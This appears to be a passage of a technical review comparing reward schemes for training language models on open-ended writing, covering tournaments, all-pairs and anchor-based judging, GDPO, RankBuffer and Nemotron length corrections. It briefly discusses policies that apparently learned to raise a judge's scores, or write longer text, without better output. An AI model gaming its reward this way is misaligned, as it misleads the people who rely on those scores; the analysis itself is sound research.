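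*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. In the paper's example, each sample in a group of two receives two rewards, each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better sample an advantage of 0.71 whether it leads on one reward or on both, whereas GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. In the experiment on reports, the separate rewards are presumably the grades for each criterion, so a criterion on which the grades are close together counts as much as one on which they are far apart.

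This may be why GDPO gained ten points in the second epoch while GRPO with the same kind of grades lost more than one point. If so, pointwise rewards are weak partly because of how the trainer combines the grades. Normalising each criterion also amplifies the judge's noise, so the method should work best when small differences in the grades reflect real differences in quality.

### What the comparisons cost

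Yang and colleagues report judge calls per prompt and running times for the first epoch, with sets of two.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 |
| Tournament, M = 1 | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 |
| Tournament, M = 2 | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 |
| Tournament, M = 3 | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 |
| Tournament, M = 4 | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 |
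| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 |

With M = 3, the tournament takes a quarter fewer calls and 23.5% less time than comparing all pairs, and it scores six points higher. With M = 4, the two methods take the same number of calls and score within a tenth of a point of each other.

The number of calls does not easily explain the training hours. Training with one tournament needs fewer calls than the eight listed for pointwise grading but takes five times as long. The figure of eight also applies only to the two pointwise methods that give each report a single grade. The three that grade every criterion separately need 40 to 56 calls, though shorter ones. Each additional tournament adds three to five hours, which suggests judging takes only about five of the 59.65 hours at M = 1. Something else must account for most of the difference from pointwise training. Agents trained by comparison may have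 searched more and written longer reports, or the runs may have used the hardware differently, but Yang and colleagues do not say. All pairs also took 15 hours longer than M = 4 with the same number of calls, even though its matches can all run at once, while a tournament must finish each round before starting the next.

The cost table leaves out sets of four, which need only three calls per tournament, two in the first round and one in the second. Sets of four with M = 8 gave the best result after two epochs, 55.09. This setting takes 24 calls per prompt, fewer than comparing all pairs, but each call contains four reports, so the judge reads 96 reports, compared with 56 for all pairs. For long reports, the cost probably depends more on the amount of text than on the number of calls.

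### The effect of M and the variation between runs

If repeating the tournament makes the reward more accurate, the score should rise with the number of tournaments, M, and then level off. Chen and colleagues found this pattern when ranking documents. On one standard test, ranking quality was 66.23 with one tournament, 69.54 with two and 71.63 with ten. The pattern was much less regular in training on reports.

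| M | Sets of two, epoch one | Epoch two | Sets of four, epoch one | Epoch two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

With sets of two, going from three repeats to four lowers the first-epoch score by 6 points and raises the second-epoch score by 7. Sets of four with M = 8 score worst of the ten settings after one epoch and best after two. Yang and colleagues explain such reversals by arguing that sharp elimination helps early in training, when the samples differ widely, and that softer selection works better later, when they are closer in quality. This could explain a difference between sets of two and sets of four, but not why three repeats do so much worse than either two or four.

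Chance is a simpler explanation, because each score comes from a single training run. The ten second-epoch scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If all ten settings were equally good, the best score would on average be nearly 5 points above the mean, and the actual best is 3.3 points above it. A fairer comparison with all pairs uses the mean of the ten settings, which is 47.15 after the first epoch and 51.81 after the second. The tournaments then lead all pairs by about one point after each epoch, and six of the ten settings score higher than all pairs after the second.

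The variation between repeated runs is unknown for this kind of training. In mathematics, it is small. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) had average scores between 49.50 and 50.22, and *QLPO* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points for two models. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 points over three runs of one fine-tuning recipe, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. A 4-point lead would be convincing if training on reports varied as little as the mathematics runs, but not if it varied as much as the fine-tuning runs. The irregular effect of M suggests that it varies much more than the mathematics runs.

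Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since each uses about 1,700 to 3,650 GPU hours. Liu, Dong and colleagues could plot the median of five runs for GDPO because they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a shorter task.

The effect of M looked more regular after longer training. At step 1,600, sets of two scored 51.91 with one repeat, 54.46 with four and 55.34 with eight. Yang and colleagues report results at that step for only these three values of M, and give no score for all pairs.

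If tournaments really are better than all pairs, the reason may be the extra weight that sets of two put on the best sample, or position bias in the all-pairs verdicts. A more accurate ranking is an unlikely reason, because all pairs already includes every match between two samples that a tournament could play. Position bias is possible because Yang and colleagues describe shuffling the samples only for the tournaments. If the all-pairs judge always saw the lower-numbered sample first, and chose the first of two equal reports 60% of the time, then in a group of equally good reports the first sample would win 4.2 of its seven matches on average and the last only 2.8. Both explanations could be tested with a run that shows each of the all-pairs matches in random order and computes rewards that favor the best sample as strongly as the tournament rewards do.

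### Other judges and smaller policies

As in ArenaRL's tests, the policies could have scored well just by learning the training judge's preferences. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, evaluate the policies from the end of the first epoch.

| Policy after epoch one | Training judge | Unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| A grade per criterion, GRPO | 42.79 | 24.22 |
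| One overall grade, GRPO | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Tournaments, average of M = 1 to 4 | 47.8 | 40.6 |

(The training-judge average is for sets of four, the default in that appendix. For sets of two it would be 48.0.)

All four tournament policies beat every baseline under the unseen judge, and their average lead over all pairs grew from under 2 points to about 5. The shared judge therefore did not create their lead at this stage. It did inflate the ranking of GRPO with a grade per criterion, which placed second among the baselines under the training judge but last among the trained policies under the unseen one. This would be expected if that policy had learned to raise its judge's scores without writing better reports.

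Both judges in this test are Qwen models and may share preferences, and no human readers took part. The test also covers only the first epoch, while the main result and GDPO's late improvement come from the second. An independent judge can considerably reduce the measured gain, as in an instruction-following experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), where the gain from training fell from 0.039 to 0.023. The answers in that second evaluation were also newly written, which may explain some of the change.

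Yang and colleagues also evaluated the same policies three times with the unseen judge, and the standard deviations were 0.1 points or less. They conclude that the improvements are stable, but repeated evaluation does not measure variation between training runs.

Two further experiments, both with sets of four, change the policy or the training judge. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the tournaments scored between 45.88 and 48.94 after two epochs, and the better of two GRPO baselines scored 41.67. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the judge, the tournaments scored between 49.28 and 55.75, and the better baseline scored 47.65. Together with the main experiment, these results are good evidence that tournaments beat GRPO with pointwise grades. Neither experiment includes the strongest competitors, all pairs and GDPO, so neither supports the tournaments' lead over them.

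Three repeats (M = 3) gave the worst result with sets of four in the main experiment, but the best with the smaller policy and the third best of four with the other judge. This makes it more likely that the low score in the main experiment was due to chance in a single run.

On the health questions of HealthBench-Professional, an outside test, tournaments and all-pairs comparison both scored higher than the best pointwise method, but tournaments averaged about the same as all-pairs comparison. The untrained policy scored 47.26 and the best pointwise method 50.55. All-pairs comparison scored 51.69, and the four tournament settings scored between 51.05 and 52.54, with an average of 51.61.

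### Why the training reward cannot show progress

Yang and colleagues warn that the average tournament reward cannot show whether training works, although a rising average reward is the first sign of this in most reinforcement learning. The tournament reward is relative, like the all-pairs win rate. With sets of two, the eight samples always share seven points per tournament, however good the reports are. All-pairs win rates in a group also have a constant total. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that training on them therefore cannot raise the group's average reward.

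The average rescaled tournament reward can rise because the judge can no longer tell the samples apart, which makes it more misleading than a flat line. If the judge ranks the samples consistently, the best one wins every tournament, the worst never gets a point, and the average is 0.29. If the samples are so similar that the results are mostly luck, repeated tournaments spread the points more evenly and the average moves closer to 0.5.

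Yang and colleagues use the training reward only to check that the reward computation behaves normally. Although the reward uses no fixed references, they track progress and compare settings by testing saved copies of the policy on DeepResearch Bench, whose stored references do not change.

The same 100 benchmark tasks are used to pick the best of ten settings at each checkpoint and to score the winner, so the winning score is probably somewhat too high. A separate set of prompts with stored reference reports would avoid this and require few extra judge calls. At M = 3, a training step with 16 prompts takes 336 judge calls, so comparing 100 new reports with their references every 100 steps would increase the number of calls by about 0.3%.

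## Ranking-based Reward Construction: anchors and rival samples in one experiment

Each recipe so far uses its own judge, task and policy, so it is hard to tell whether stored references or rival samples work better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both with the same policy, judge and training prompts in *RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction). Their tests cover chat requests, multiple-choice questions and mathematics, but not long documents.

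### A good judge that gives poor scores

Wang and colleagues first trained two reward models from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 40,500 human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset. One is a scorer that gives each answer a number, and the other is a judge that writes an analysis of two answers and then names the better one. The judge was clearly more accurate on two benchmarks of preference judgments, but it had little advantage as a source of rewards. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a policy trained with the judge scored 31.4%, and one trained with the scorer scored 30.5%.

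The weak point of the usual method is how it turns a verdict into a score. The judge compares a sample with a refreshed anchor, and the reward is the judge's probability of naming the sample the winner. The judge writes its analysis first, which usually settles the verdict, so the probability ends up close to 0 or 1. In a related model that grades one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such a reward should show how clearly the sample won, but it contains little more information than a win or a loss against one anchor.

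Part of the judge's lead in accuracy may come from better training data, which included written explanations that the other model was not trained on. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gap between a judge's benchmark results and its usefulness in training, but partly attributes it to the field's reliance on pairwise evaluation. It proposes a better pointwise judge, the opposite of RRC's remedy.

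### Counting wins over rivals or over anchors

RRC ignores the probabilities and counts verdicts. It does this in two ways.

- In **self-competitive ranking**, the judge compares every pair of samples in a group. A sample's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins, so it ranges from 0 to 0.7 in a group of eight. This is an all-pairs comparison.
- In **anchor-guided ranking**, the judge compares every sample with each of several fixed anchors. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors the sample beats. The main experiments use eight anchors per prompt.

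A "reference policy" writes the anchors before training, and they stay fixed. Wang and colleagues don't name the exact model, but the term usually means a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. If so, a new sample wins about half of its comparisons at the start, and the policy avoids the run of losses that initially made the teacher's reports useless in *QUEST*.

Using several anchors also gives the reward more levels. The judge cannot declare a tie, but two samples get the same reward if they beat the same number of anchors. At the start of training, samples and anchors are of similar quality, so we can treat their order as random. With a consistent judge, two samples tie if none of the n anchors ranks between them, so the probability of a tie is 2/(n + 2).

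| Anchors | Pairs of samples that tie | Comparisons for eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 16 |
| 8 | 20% | 64 |
| 16 | 11% | 128 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 2,048 |

Self-competitive ranking produces no ties when the judge is consistent. If the verdicts form a cycle, some samples can have equal numbers of wins. The paper's formula then gives them equal rewards, while its pseudocode sorts them and gives each a different rank.

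Wang and colleagues want the gap between two rewards to reflect the gap in quality, and they argue that win counts achieve this. But an error-free judge would always give the eight samples 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, no matter how far apart they are in quality. Win counts reflect the size of a gap only because real judges make more mistakes when two samples are close in quality. Anchors suit this aim better, since more of them usually fall between two samples when the gap is large.

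### Should the anchors improve with the policy?

The RRC paper gives a theoretical argument for keeping the anchors fixed. If the current policy generated them, every update would also improve the anchors, so the same text would receive a lower reward later in training. The gradient of the expected reward would then have a second term, from the change in the anchors.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Under GRPO, a drop that affects all samples equally leaves their advantages unchanged. The training algorithm also doesn't follow the second term. If it did, the policy would learn nothing, because a policy always wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the two terms would cancel. The argument would also apply to self-competitive ranking, whose rivals come from the current policy, yet that variant works nearly as well in the experiments.

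The argument also leaves out saturation, which the policy does not seem to have reached in these runs. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 27.4% before reinforcement learning to 41.3% in the best run. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a policy that improves this much beats its earlier self about 65% of the time, so anchors from the starting policy would still have divided its samples well into wins and losses.

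With a much stronger policy, using several anchors would delay saturation but not prevent it. Suppose each sample beats each of eight equally good anchors 95% of the time, independently. Only about 4% of groups would then have identical rewards, compared with 66% for a single anchor. But most of the reward differences within the other groups would be due to chance. Eight anchors at this win rate provide about as much information as one and a half anchors that the policy beats half the time.

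### When anchors are cheaper

For m samples and n anchors, self-competitive ranking requires m(m − 1)/2 comparisons and anchor-guided ranking requires m × n. With eight samples, self-competitive ranking requires 28 comparisons, and anchor-guided ranking with two anchors requires 16. Anchor-guided ranking requires fewer comparisons whenever n is below (m − 1)/2, which means at most three anchors for eight samples and at most seven for 16.

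In several places, Wang and colleagues give the complexity of comparing all pairs as m log m, although their own formula is quadratic. A sorting algorithm could take roughly m log m comparisons, but RRC compares every pair. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the complexity of pairwise judging as quadratic and train a pointwise judge to avoid it.

Wang and colleagues say that the number of anchors is typically below (m − 1)/2 in practice, but their main experiments compare each of eight samples with each of eight anchors. That takes 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair of samples. The good results for anchors described below therefore used more judging than all-pairs comparison would have.

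Oddly, training was still faster with anchors, taking 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for all pairs. Wang and colleagues credit the stored anchors, which take about an hour to write on 16 GPUs, but all-pairs comparison needs no anchors, so storing them does not explain the difference. Judge calls do not explain it either, since using eight votes per comparison instead of one added only 1.2 hours with anchors and 2.0 hours with all pairs. The two pipelines may have differed in some other way, so these times are weak evidence that anchors need less compute.

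### Votes and cycles

A judge that writes an analysis can reach a different verdict each time, so RRC can sample several verdicts on the same pair and take the majority. If the judge picks the better text in 75% of independent verdicts, a majority of eight will pick it about 93% of the time, counting a 4–4 split as half a win.

Voting can't correct a consistent bias and may amplify it. RRC shows each pair in a random order, but it repeats the votes on "identical inputs", which suggests that all eight use the same order. A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 60% of the time would then favour it in about 71% of majority votes. Because the order is random, this bias doesn't help any sample on average, but it does add noise. Using each order for half of the votes would remove most of the problem without requiring more votes.

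Votes also help when verdicts form a cycle. Suppose the judge casts eight votes on each pair of three texts.

- A beats B by 7 to 1.
- B beats C by 6 to 2.
- C beats A by 5 to 3.

Each text has one win, so counting wins gives all three the same reward. RRC instead applies the Kemeny rule, which selects the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts one vote for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A, eight in total. The order C, A, B contradicts ten votes, and the other four orders contradict at least twelve. RRC therefore uses the order A, B, C, which reverses the closest result, C's win over A. A gets a reward of 0.2, B gets 0.1 and C gets 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, whereas equal rewards would have given all three texts an advantage of zero.

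Eight texts have 40,320 possible orders, and RRC uses a shortcut instead of checking them all. It accepts results from most to least lopsided, skipping any that contradict the order so far. This gives the same answer as a full check in the example, but it can miss the best order in other cases.

The repair needs several votes per pair. With only one, all three results in a cycle have equal weight, so the choice of which to overrule is arbitrary. The repair also replaces the tie with a full-sized difference in reward, even though the judge preferred C to A in five of eight votes. If the cycle reflects a real trade-off, such as between coverage and style, equal rewards may be more accurate. Anchor-guided ranking has no such repair because it never compares the samples with each other.

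### Results for the two variants

The policy in the main experiments is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after further imitation training. It writes its reasoning before each answer, but the judge receives only the answer. The scores below come from runs with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
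| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no analysis by the judge | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Self-competitive | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Self-competitive, eight votes and cycle repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Anchor-guided | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchor-guided, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

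The abstract of *RRC* highlights increases from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0 to 11.2 on Arena-Hard v2. In both cases, the lower score is from the better of the two probability baselines, and the higher score is from anchor-guided ranking with eight votes per comparison. With one vote per comparison, self-competitive ranking beats the first baseline by an average of 4.3 points over the five tests, and anchor-guided ranking by 5.4.

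The paper's introduction reports a rise from 52.9 to 57.3 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the policy had scored 55.4 before reinforcement learning, and training with probabilities lowered that to 52.9. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from avoiding this loss, and the improvement over the starting policy is only 1.9 points.

Anchors have a small but fairly regular lead over rivals. Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment with two sizes of judge, and with policies that do or do not write out their reasoning. With one vote, anchors scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons, and their average lead over all 20 was 0.8 points. With eight votes, they again led in 16 of 20, and the average lead was 0.9 points. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives the difference between two scores a standard error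 of roughly 2.4 points. The 20 comparisons are also not independent, because the scores come from the same few training runs. Anchors used more than twice as many pairwise comparisons as rivals, which could explain a lead of this size.

With a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B, anchors led by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the policy wrote out its reasoning and trailed by 2.0 when it didn't. Their largest leads were on MMLU-Redux and MATH-500.

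Another test gave the probability baseline as many judge calls as RRC. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the baseline scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when it used a majority vote against the single refreshed anchor, and 30.1 when it averaged the probabilities. Self-competitive ranking scored 36.4 and anchor-guided ranking 35.8. Comparing against several different texts therefore seems more useful than comparing repeatedly against one. However, the anchor-guided runs differ from the baseline in both the number of references and who writes them. A run with eight refreshed anchors would show which of these matters.

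For every run, Wang and colleagues kept the saved copy of the policy that did best on a validation set. This is good practice for choosing a model, but it means the final scores cannot show whether one of the rewards stopped working later in training.

### More anchors and more votes

In groups of eight and of 16, scores rose with the number of votes and the number of anchors, with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit. With 256 anchors, scores levelled off or fell slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the anchors.

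The table of ties suggests a simpler reason for the levelling off. Going from one anchor to eight reduces the share of tied pairs from 67% to 20%. At 16 anchors only 11% of pairs are still tied, so going to 256 can remove no more than that. Similar anchors would waste comparisons but should not make the ranking worse, so a slight decline could be due to chance.

The self-competitive runs with eight votes also include cycle repair, so some of the apparent benefit of voting comes from the repair. Removing it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and by 1.9 with the larger one. If this test used the same settings as the main results, self-competitive ranking with eight votes but no repair would have scored 38.1 with the larger judge, slightly below the 38.7 it reached with one vote.

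### A later test reverses the order

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a third method and tests it against both RRC variants, all with the same policy and judge. For each prompt, the method keeps a list of earlier answers ordered by quality. The judge places every new sample in this list and then ranks only the samples that landed in the same gap. The list starts with four answers from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. During training, the method adds samples that fall beyond either end of the list or into a crowded gap.

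| Reward | Compared with | Judge calls | Average score | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, GRPO | Nothing | 31,000 | 53.06 | 65.42 |
| RRC, anchor-guided | Seven Nectar answers | 219,000 | 51.61 | 64.79 |
| RankBuffer, list only | Growing list | 31,000 | 54.34 | 65.89 |
| RankBuffer | Growing list and some samples | 37,000 | 57.27 | 67.27 |
| RRC, self-competitive | All other samples | 104,000 | 57.71 | 68.70 |

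(The average covers four benchmarks, including WritingBench.)

Self-competitive ranking did best in this test, while anchor-guided ranking did worse than ordinary pointwise grades. The 6.1-point gap between the two ranking methods is much larger than any that Wang and colleagues found, and it is in the opposite direction.

The likely reason is the choice of anchors. Because the RRC paper does not specify a public reference model, the researchers used the seven Nectar answers, and the policy soon produced better ones. Samples that had beaten every earlier answer made up 71% of the top tenth of RankBuffer's lists by the end of the first pass through the data, and 82% after the fourth. The lists are short, so by the end of the first pass the best stored answer had probably lost its place on about seven prompts in ten. When several samples beat every anchor, only comparing them with each other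 can separate them. Without this final ranking, RankBuffer's average fell by 2.9 points.

Two further runs kept RankBuffer's lists unchanged during training. This lowered the average from 57.27 to 55.01 with Nectar answers, but raised it from 55.34 to 56.54 with answers the policy had written in the first pass. Fixed anchors from the early policy therefore worked better than fixed anchors from elsewhere, which fits Wang and colleagues' results. The evidence is limited because these runs also rank samples against each other, and a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

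Self-competitive ranking also did well in a second outside test. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with 16 methods in its main comparison. Self-competitive ranking averaged 61.79 over four benchmarks, compared with 56.09 for the best method with plain pointwise grades. The paper's own method, which compares all pairs on each criterion separately, reached 63.02 but took 112 judge calls per group instead of 28.

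Both tests also include a version that keeps only the order of the samples and discards their win counts. This version scored 61.49 in the test by Shen and colleagues, 0.3 points below self-competitive ranking, and 56.38 in *RankBuffer*, 1.3 points below. The size of the gaps between win counts, which Wang and colleagues consider essential, therefore seems to matter much less than the order.

### How much applies to long writing

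The case for comparing samples with each other carries over to writing better than the case for anchors does. On WritingBench, self-competitive ranking beat GRPO with pointwise grades by 3.3 points in *RankBuffer* and by 1.0 in the Qwen3-8B runs of *MatrixReward*. Its leads on AlpacaEval 2 were larger, at 10.2 and 19.8 points, but that benchmark reports win rates, which usually vary more than WritingBench's average grades. The policies could write at most 4,096 tokens in one test and 2,048 in the other, so neither involved very long texts.

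The RRC judges are a greater obstacle because they are small models trained on preferences between chat answers, and a long report gives them more to read and more qualities to weigh. If that produces more cycles, the Kemeny repair would matter more, and so would whether a clear order exists at all.

Text length also affects how much compute each method needs. With eight samples, the judge reads 56 texts to compare all pairs, 32 to compare each sample with two anchors, and 128 to compare each with eight anchors. At 10,000 tokens per text, that is 560,000, 320,000 and 1.28 million tokens per prompt. Writing the anchors takes little compute for chat but a lot for a research agent, which has to complete a full search for each one. Writing eight anchors per prompt would take as much compute as sampling a group of eight once for every prompt.

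Anchors from the starting policy could still remain useful for a long time. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the trained policy beat its starting model on about 75% of short stories after 1,300 steps, so comparing samples with the starting model's stories would still have separated good ones from weak ones. For long reports, using two or three such anchors would take less compute than comparing every pair of samples, but RRC's main results all use eight anchors.

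## All pairs, one pivot or no pairs in general-purpose training

A general-purpose model has to learn mathematics, programming and tool use as well as writing. Open-ended prompts therefore get only part of the training run, and the judge shares hardware with other tasks. Developers of these models have used all-pairs comparison, pairing schemes that need fewer comparisons, stored references and pointwise scores.

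### Nemotron-Cascade 2: all pairs for about 30 steps

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained in stages. The stage for human preferences comes after training on instruction following and a mixture of other tasks, and before training on long documents and code. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on human preferences, compares every pair of responses to the same prompt.

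This takes 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per step. The stage lasts only about 30 steps, so even comparing all pairs takes roughly 460,000 judgments in total. These numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders, which the description does not specify.

The other stages limit this one. A penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier version to protect its other abilities. The team also trains only the mode in which the model reasons before answering. Also training the mode without reasoning gave slightly better benchmark scores but damaged instruction following too badly for later training to fully repair.

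In a separate run, preference training raised the model's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 40.6 to 68.6 after 100 steps and to 71.2 after 160. Distillation, in which the model learns to match the word probabilities of specialised teacher models, reached 71.0 in 52 steps. It needed no comparisons of its own, but one of the teachers had already been through preference training.

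### Nemotron 3 Nano: a circle instead of all pairs

Nemotron-Cascade 2 takes its method of combining scores from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an earlier NVIDIA model built on the same pretrained network. Nano's developers also used groups of 16 responses, but they thought comparing all 120 pairs for each prompt would take too much computation. Instead, they arranged the responses in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with the next, which made 16 comparisons per prompt.

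Each response appears in two matches, once in first place and once in second, so a constant bonus for the first text cancels out.

The judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two helpfulness scores differ, the ranking has no effect. If they are equal, the trainer adds 3.5 − s to the first score and s − 3.5 to the second, where s is the ranking. A response's reward is the average of its scores from its two matches.

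This tie-break can push two responses with equal scores further apart than two with different scores. Responses that score 4 and 3 stay one point apart, while two that both score 4, with a ranking of 2, end up at 5.5 and 2.5, three points apart. The ranking scale has no midpoint, so even the weakest preference separates tied responses by a full point.

Most of the circle's reward resolution comes from using scores instead of wins. If the trainer counted wins, each response could have only zero, one or two. With a consistent judge and a random arrangement, a third of the responses would win both matches, including some mediocre ones placed between weaker neighbours.

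Yang and colleagues therefore kept Nano's way of combining scores but replaced the circle with all pairs. If they average the scores in the same way, each reward uses 15 scores instead of two. If the judge's errors are independent, this reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.7 but requires 7.5 times as many comparisons.

The Nemotron-Cascade 2 developers say they compare all pairs to ensure high-quality training signals, but they report no run with the circle. The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores 78.7 on creative writing, compared with 63.2 for Nano. The two models also differ in their fine-tuning data, their other training stages and the use of distillation, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of pairing.

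### Why length needs its own correction

Nano's developers found that responses could quickly grow longer during preference training, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. Longer reasoning can improve an answer slightly and so earn a higher reward, and the judge cannot penalize the extra text because it does not read the reasoning.

Comparison within a group doesn't stop this growth. Suppose the longer responses in each group tend to win. The update makes long responses more likely, so the responses in the next group are longer on average, and the longest of them tend to win again. If all 16 responses double in length, their win rates can stay the same. With a fixed anchor, the pressure toward longer responses would weaken once the policy won nearly every comparison, but only because the reward had saturated.

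The Nano recipe adds a length term to the reward. For the reasoning, it computes

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the reasoning in the same group. The shortest reasoning gets w = 1 and the longest gets 0. The trainer subtracts the group's average w and adds half of the result to the reward. It then does the same for the length of the answer. Subtracting the average makes the length terms add up to zero but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

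A response with both the longest reasoning and the longest answer therefore needs a quality score one point higher to match a response that is shortest in both. A second rule, the conciseness bonus, adds 0.5 for the shortest reasoning in the group and another 0.5 for the shortest answer. A response can earn these bonuses only if its quality score reaches the group's 80th percentile, so the policy can't earn them with short but poor answers.

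The correction is relative to the group because difficult prompts need more text than easy ones, and a fixed limit would treat them alike. But the formula ignores the size of the length differences. A response with 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets the same lead over one with 1,010 as over one with 10,000. If the judge gives all responses the same score, length alone decides the advantages, and GRPO scales them up to full size.

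With these terms, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, according to the Nano report. It gives no separate results for the length term and the conciseness bonus, so either alone might have been enough.

### Pointwise scores, a pivot and all pairs in one test

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs directly. Most of the paper is about mathematics and physics, but this test uses open-ended text. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trains on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An untrained copy of the same model judges the responses, which come in groups of eight and have at most 4,096 tokens each.

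The runs differ in how many responses the judge reads at once:

- **Pointwise:** the judge scores each response alone.
- **Pivot:** it compares one random response with each of the other seven, in both orders.
- **All pairs:** it compares every pair in both orders.
- **Triplets:** it scores every possible set of three.

In the pairwise runs, the judge scores both responses from 0 to 10, and a response's reward is its average score over all its comparisons. The pivot run's reward is therefore less coarse than Writing-Zero's. The last four columns show win rates in percent.

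| Reward | Judge calls for eight responses | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 39.2 | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 49.2 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Triplets | 56 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

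(The paper lists 2n calls for the pivot and n(n − 1)/2 for all pairs, but showing both orders takes 2(n − 1) and n(n − 1). The triplet figure counts each set once.)

All-pairs comparison beats the pivot on every measure but takes four times as many calls. Its lead on hard prompts is larger than the reported error margins. On creative writing, it leads by only 0.8 points, and each score has a margin of more than a point. Its lead over pointwise scoring there is 2.3 points, just outside the combined margin. These margins do not cover variation between training runs.

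Length explains part of the pivot's deficit on AlpacaEval 2. The pivot trails all pairs by 6.4 points before the benchmark's length correction and by 2.9 after it. The correction lowers the all-pairs score by 5.3 points and the pointwise score by 6.1, but it lowers the pivot's score by only 1.8, about as much as the untrained model's. The all-pairs and pointwise policies therefore probably learned to write longer answers, which won them some of their extra comparisons. This experiment had no length correction like Nano's.

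The pivot and all pairs also differ in the number of scores per response, as well as in the number of opponents. Each response's reward averages 14 scores under all pairs but only two under the pivot, except for the pivot response itself. A small judge makes many random errors, so more scores could help even if they all came from comparisons with the same opponent. Repeating each comparison with the pivot four times would use the same number of calls as all pairs and separate the effect of more scores from the effect of more opponents.

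A good pointwise model can also compete with pairwise comparison on writing. In the paper's main comparison, Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 15.8 on creative writing, about a point above all pairs, but did worse on hard prompts. Aggarwal and colleagues prefer comparisons only for open-ended tasks and use pointwise judgments for mathematics.

### Training a pointwise judge on pairs

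Song and colleagues argue that the judge should learn from comparisons but not make them during policy training. Their method, IRPM, starts from pairs of responses in which people preferred one.

1. The judge reads the preferred response alone and scores it four times, with a written critique each time. It then does the same for the rejected response.
2. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the average score of the rejected one, and −1 otherwise. The rule for the rejected response is the reverse.
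3. If people had a strong preference, the score must clear the other average by more than one point.
4. GRPO updates the judge, normalising the rewards separately for each response.

Suppose the preferred response receives scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, and the rejected one averages 6. The first three scores earn +1 and the last earns −1. If the preference were strong, the 7 would also earn −1. Rewarding the judge for the size of the gap worked badly because it pushed the scores further apart until training collapsed.

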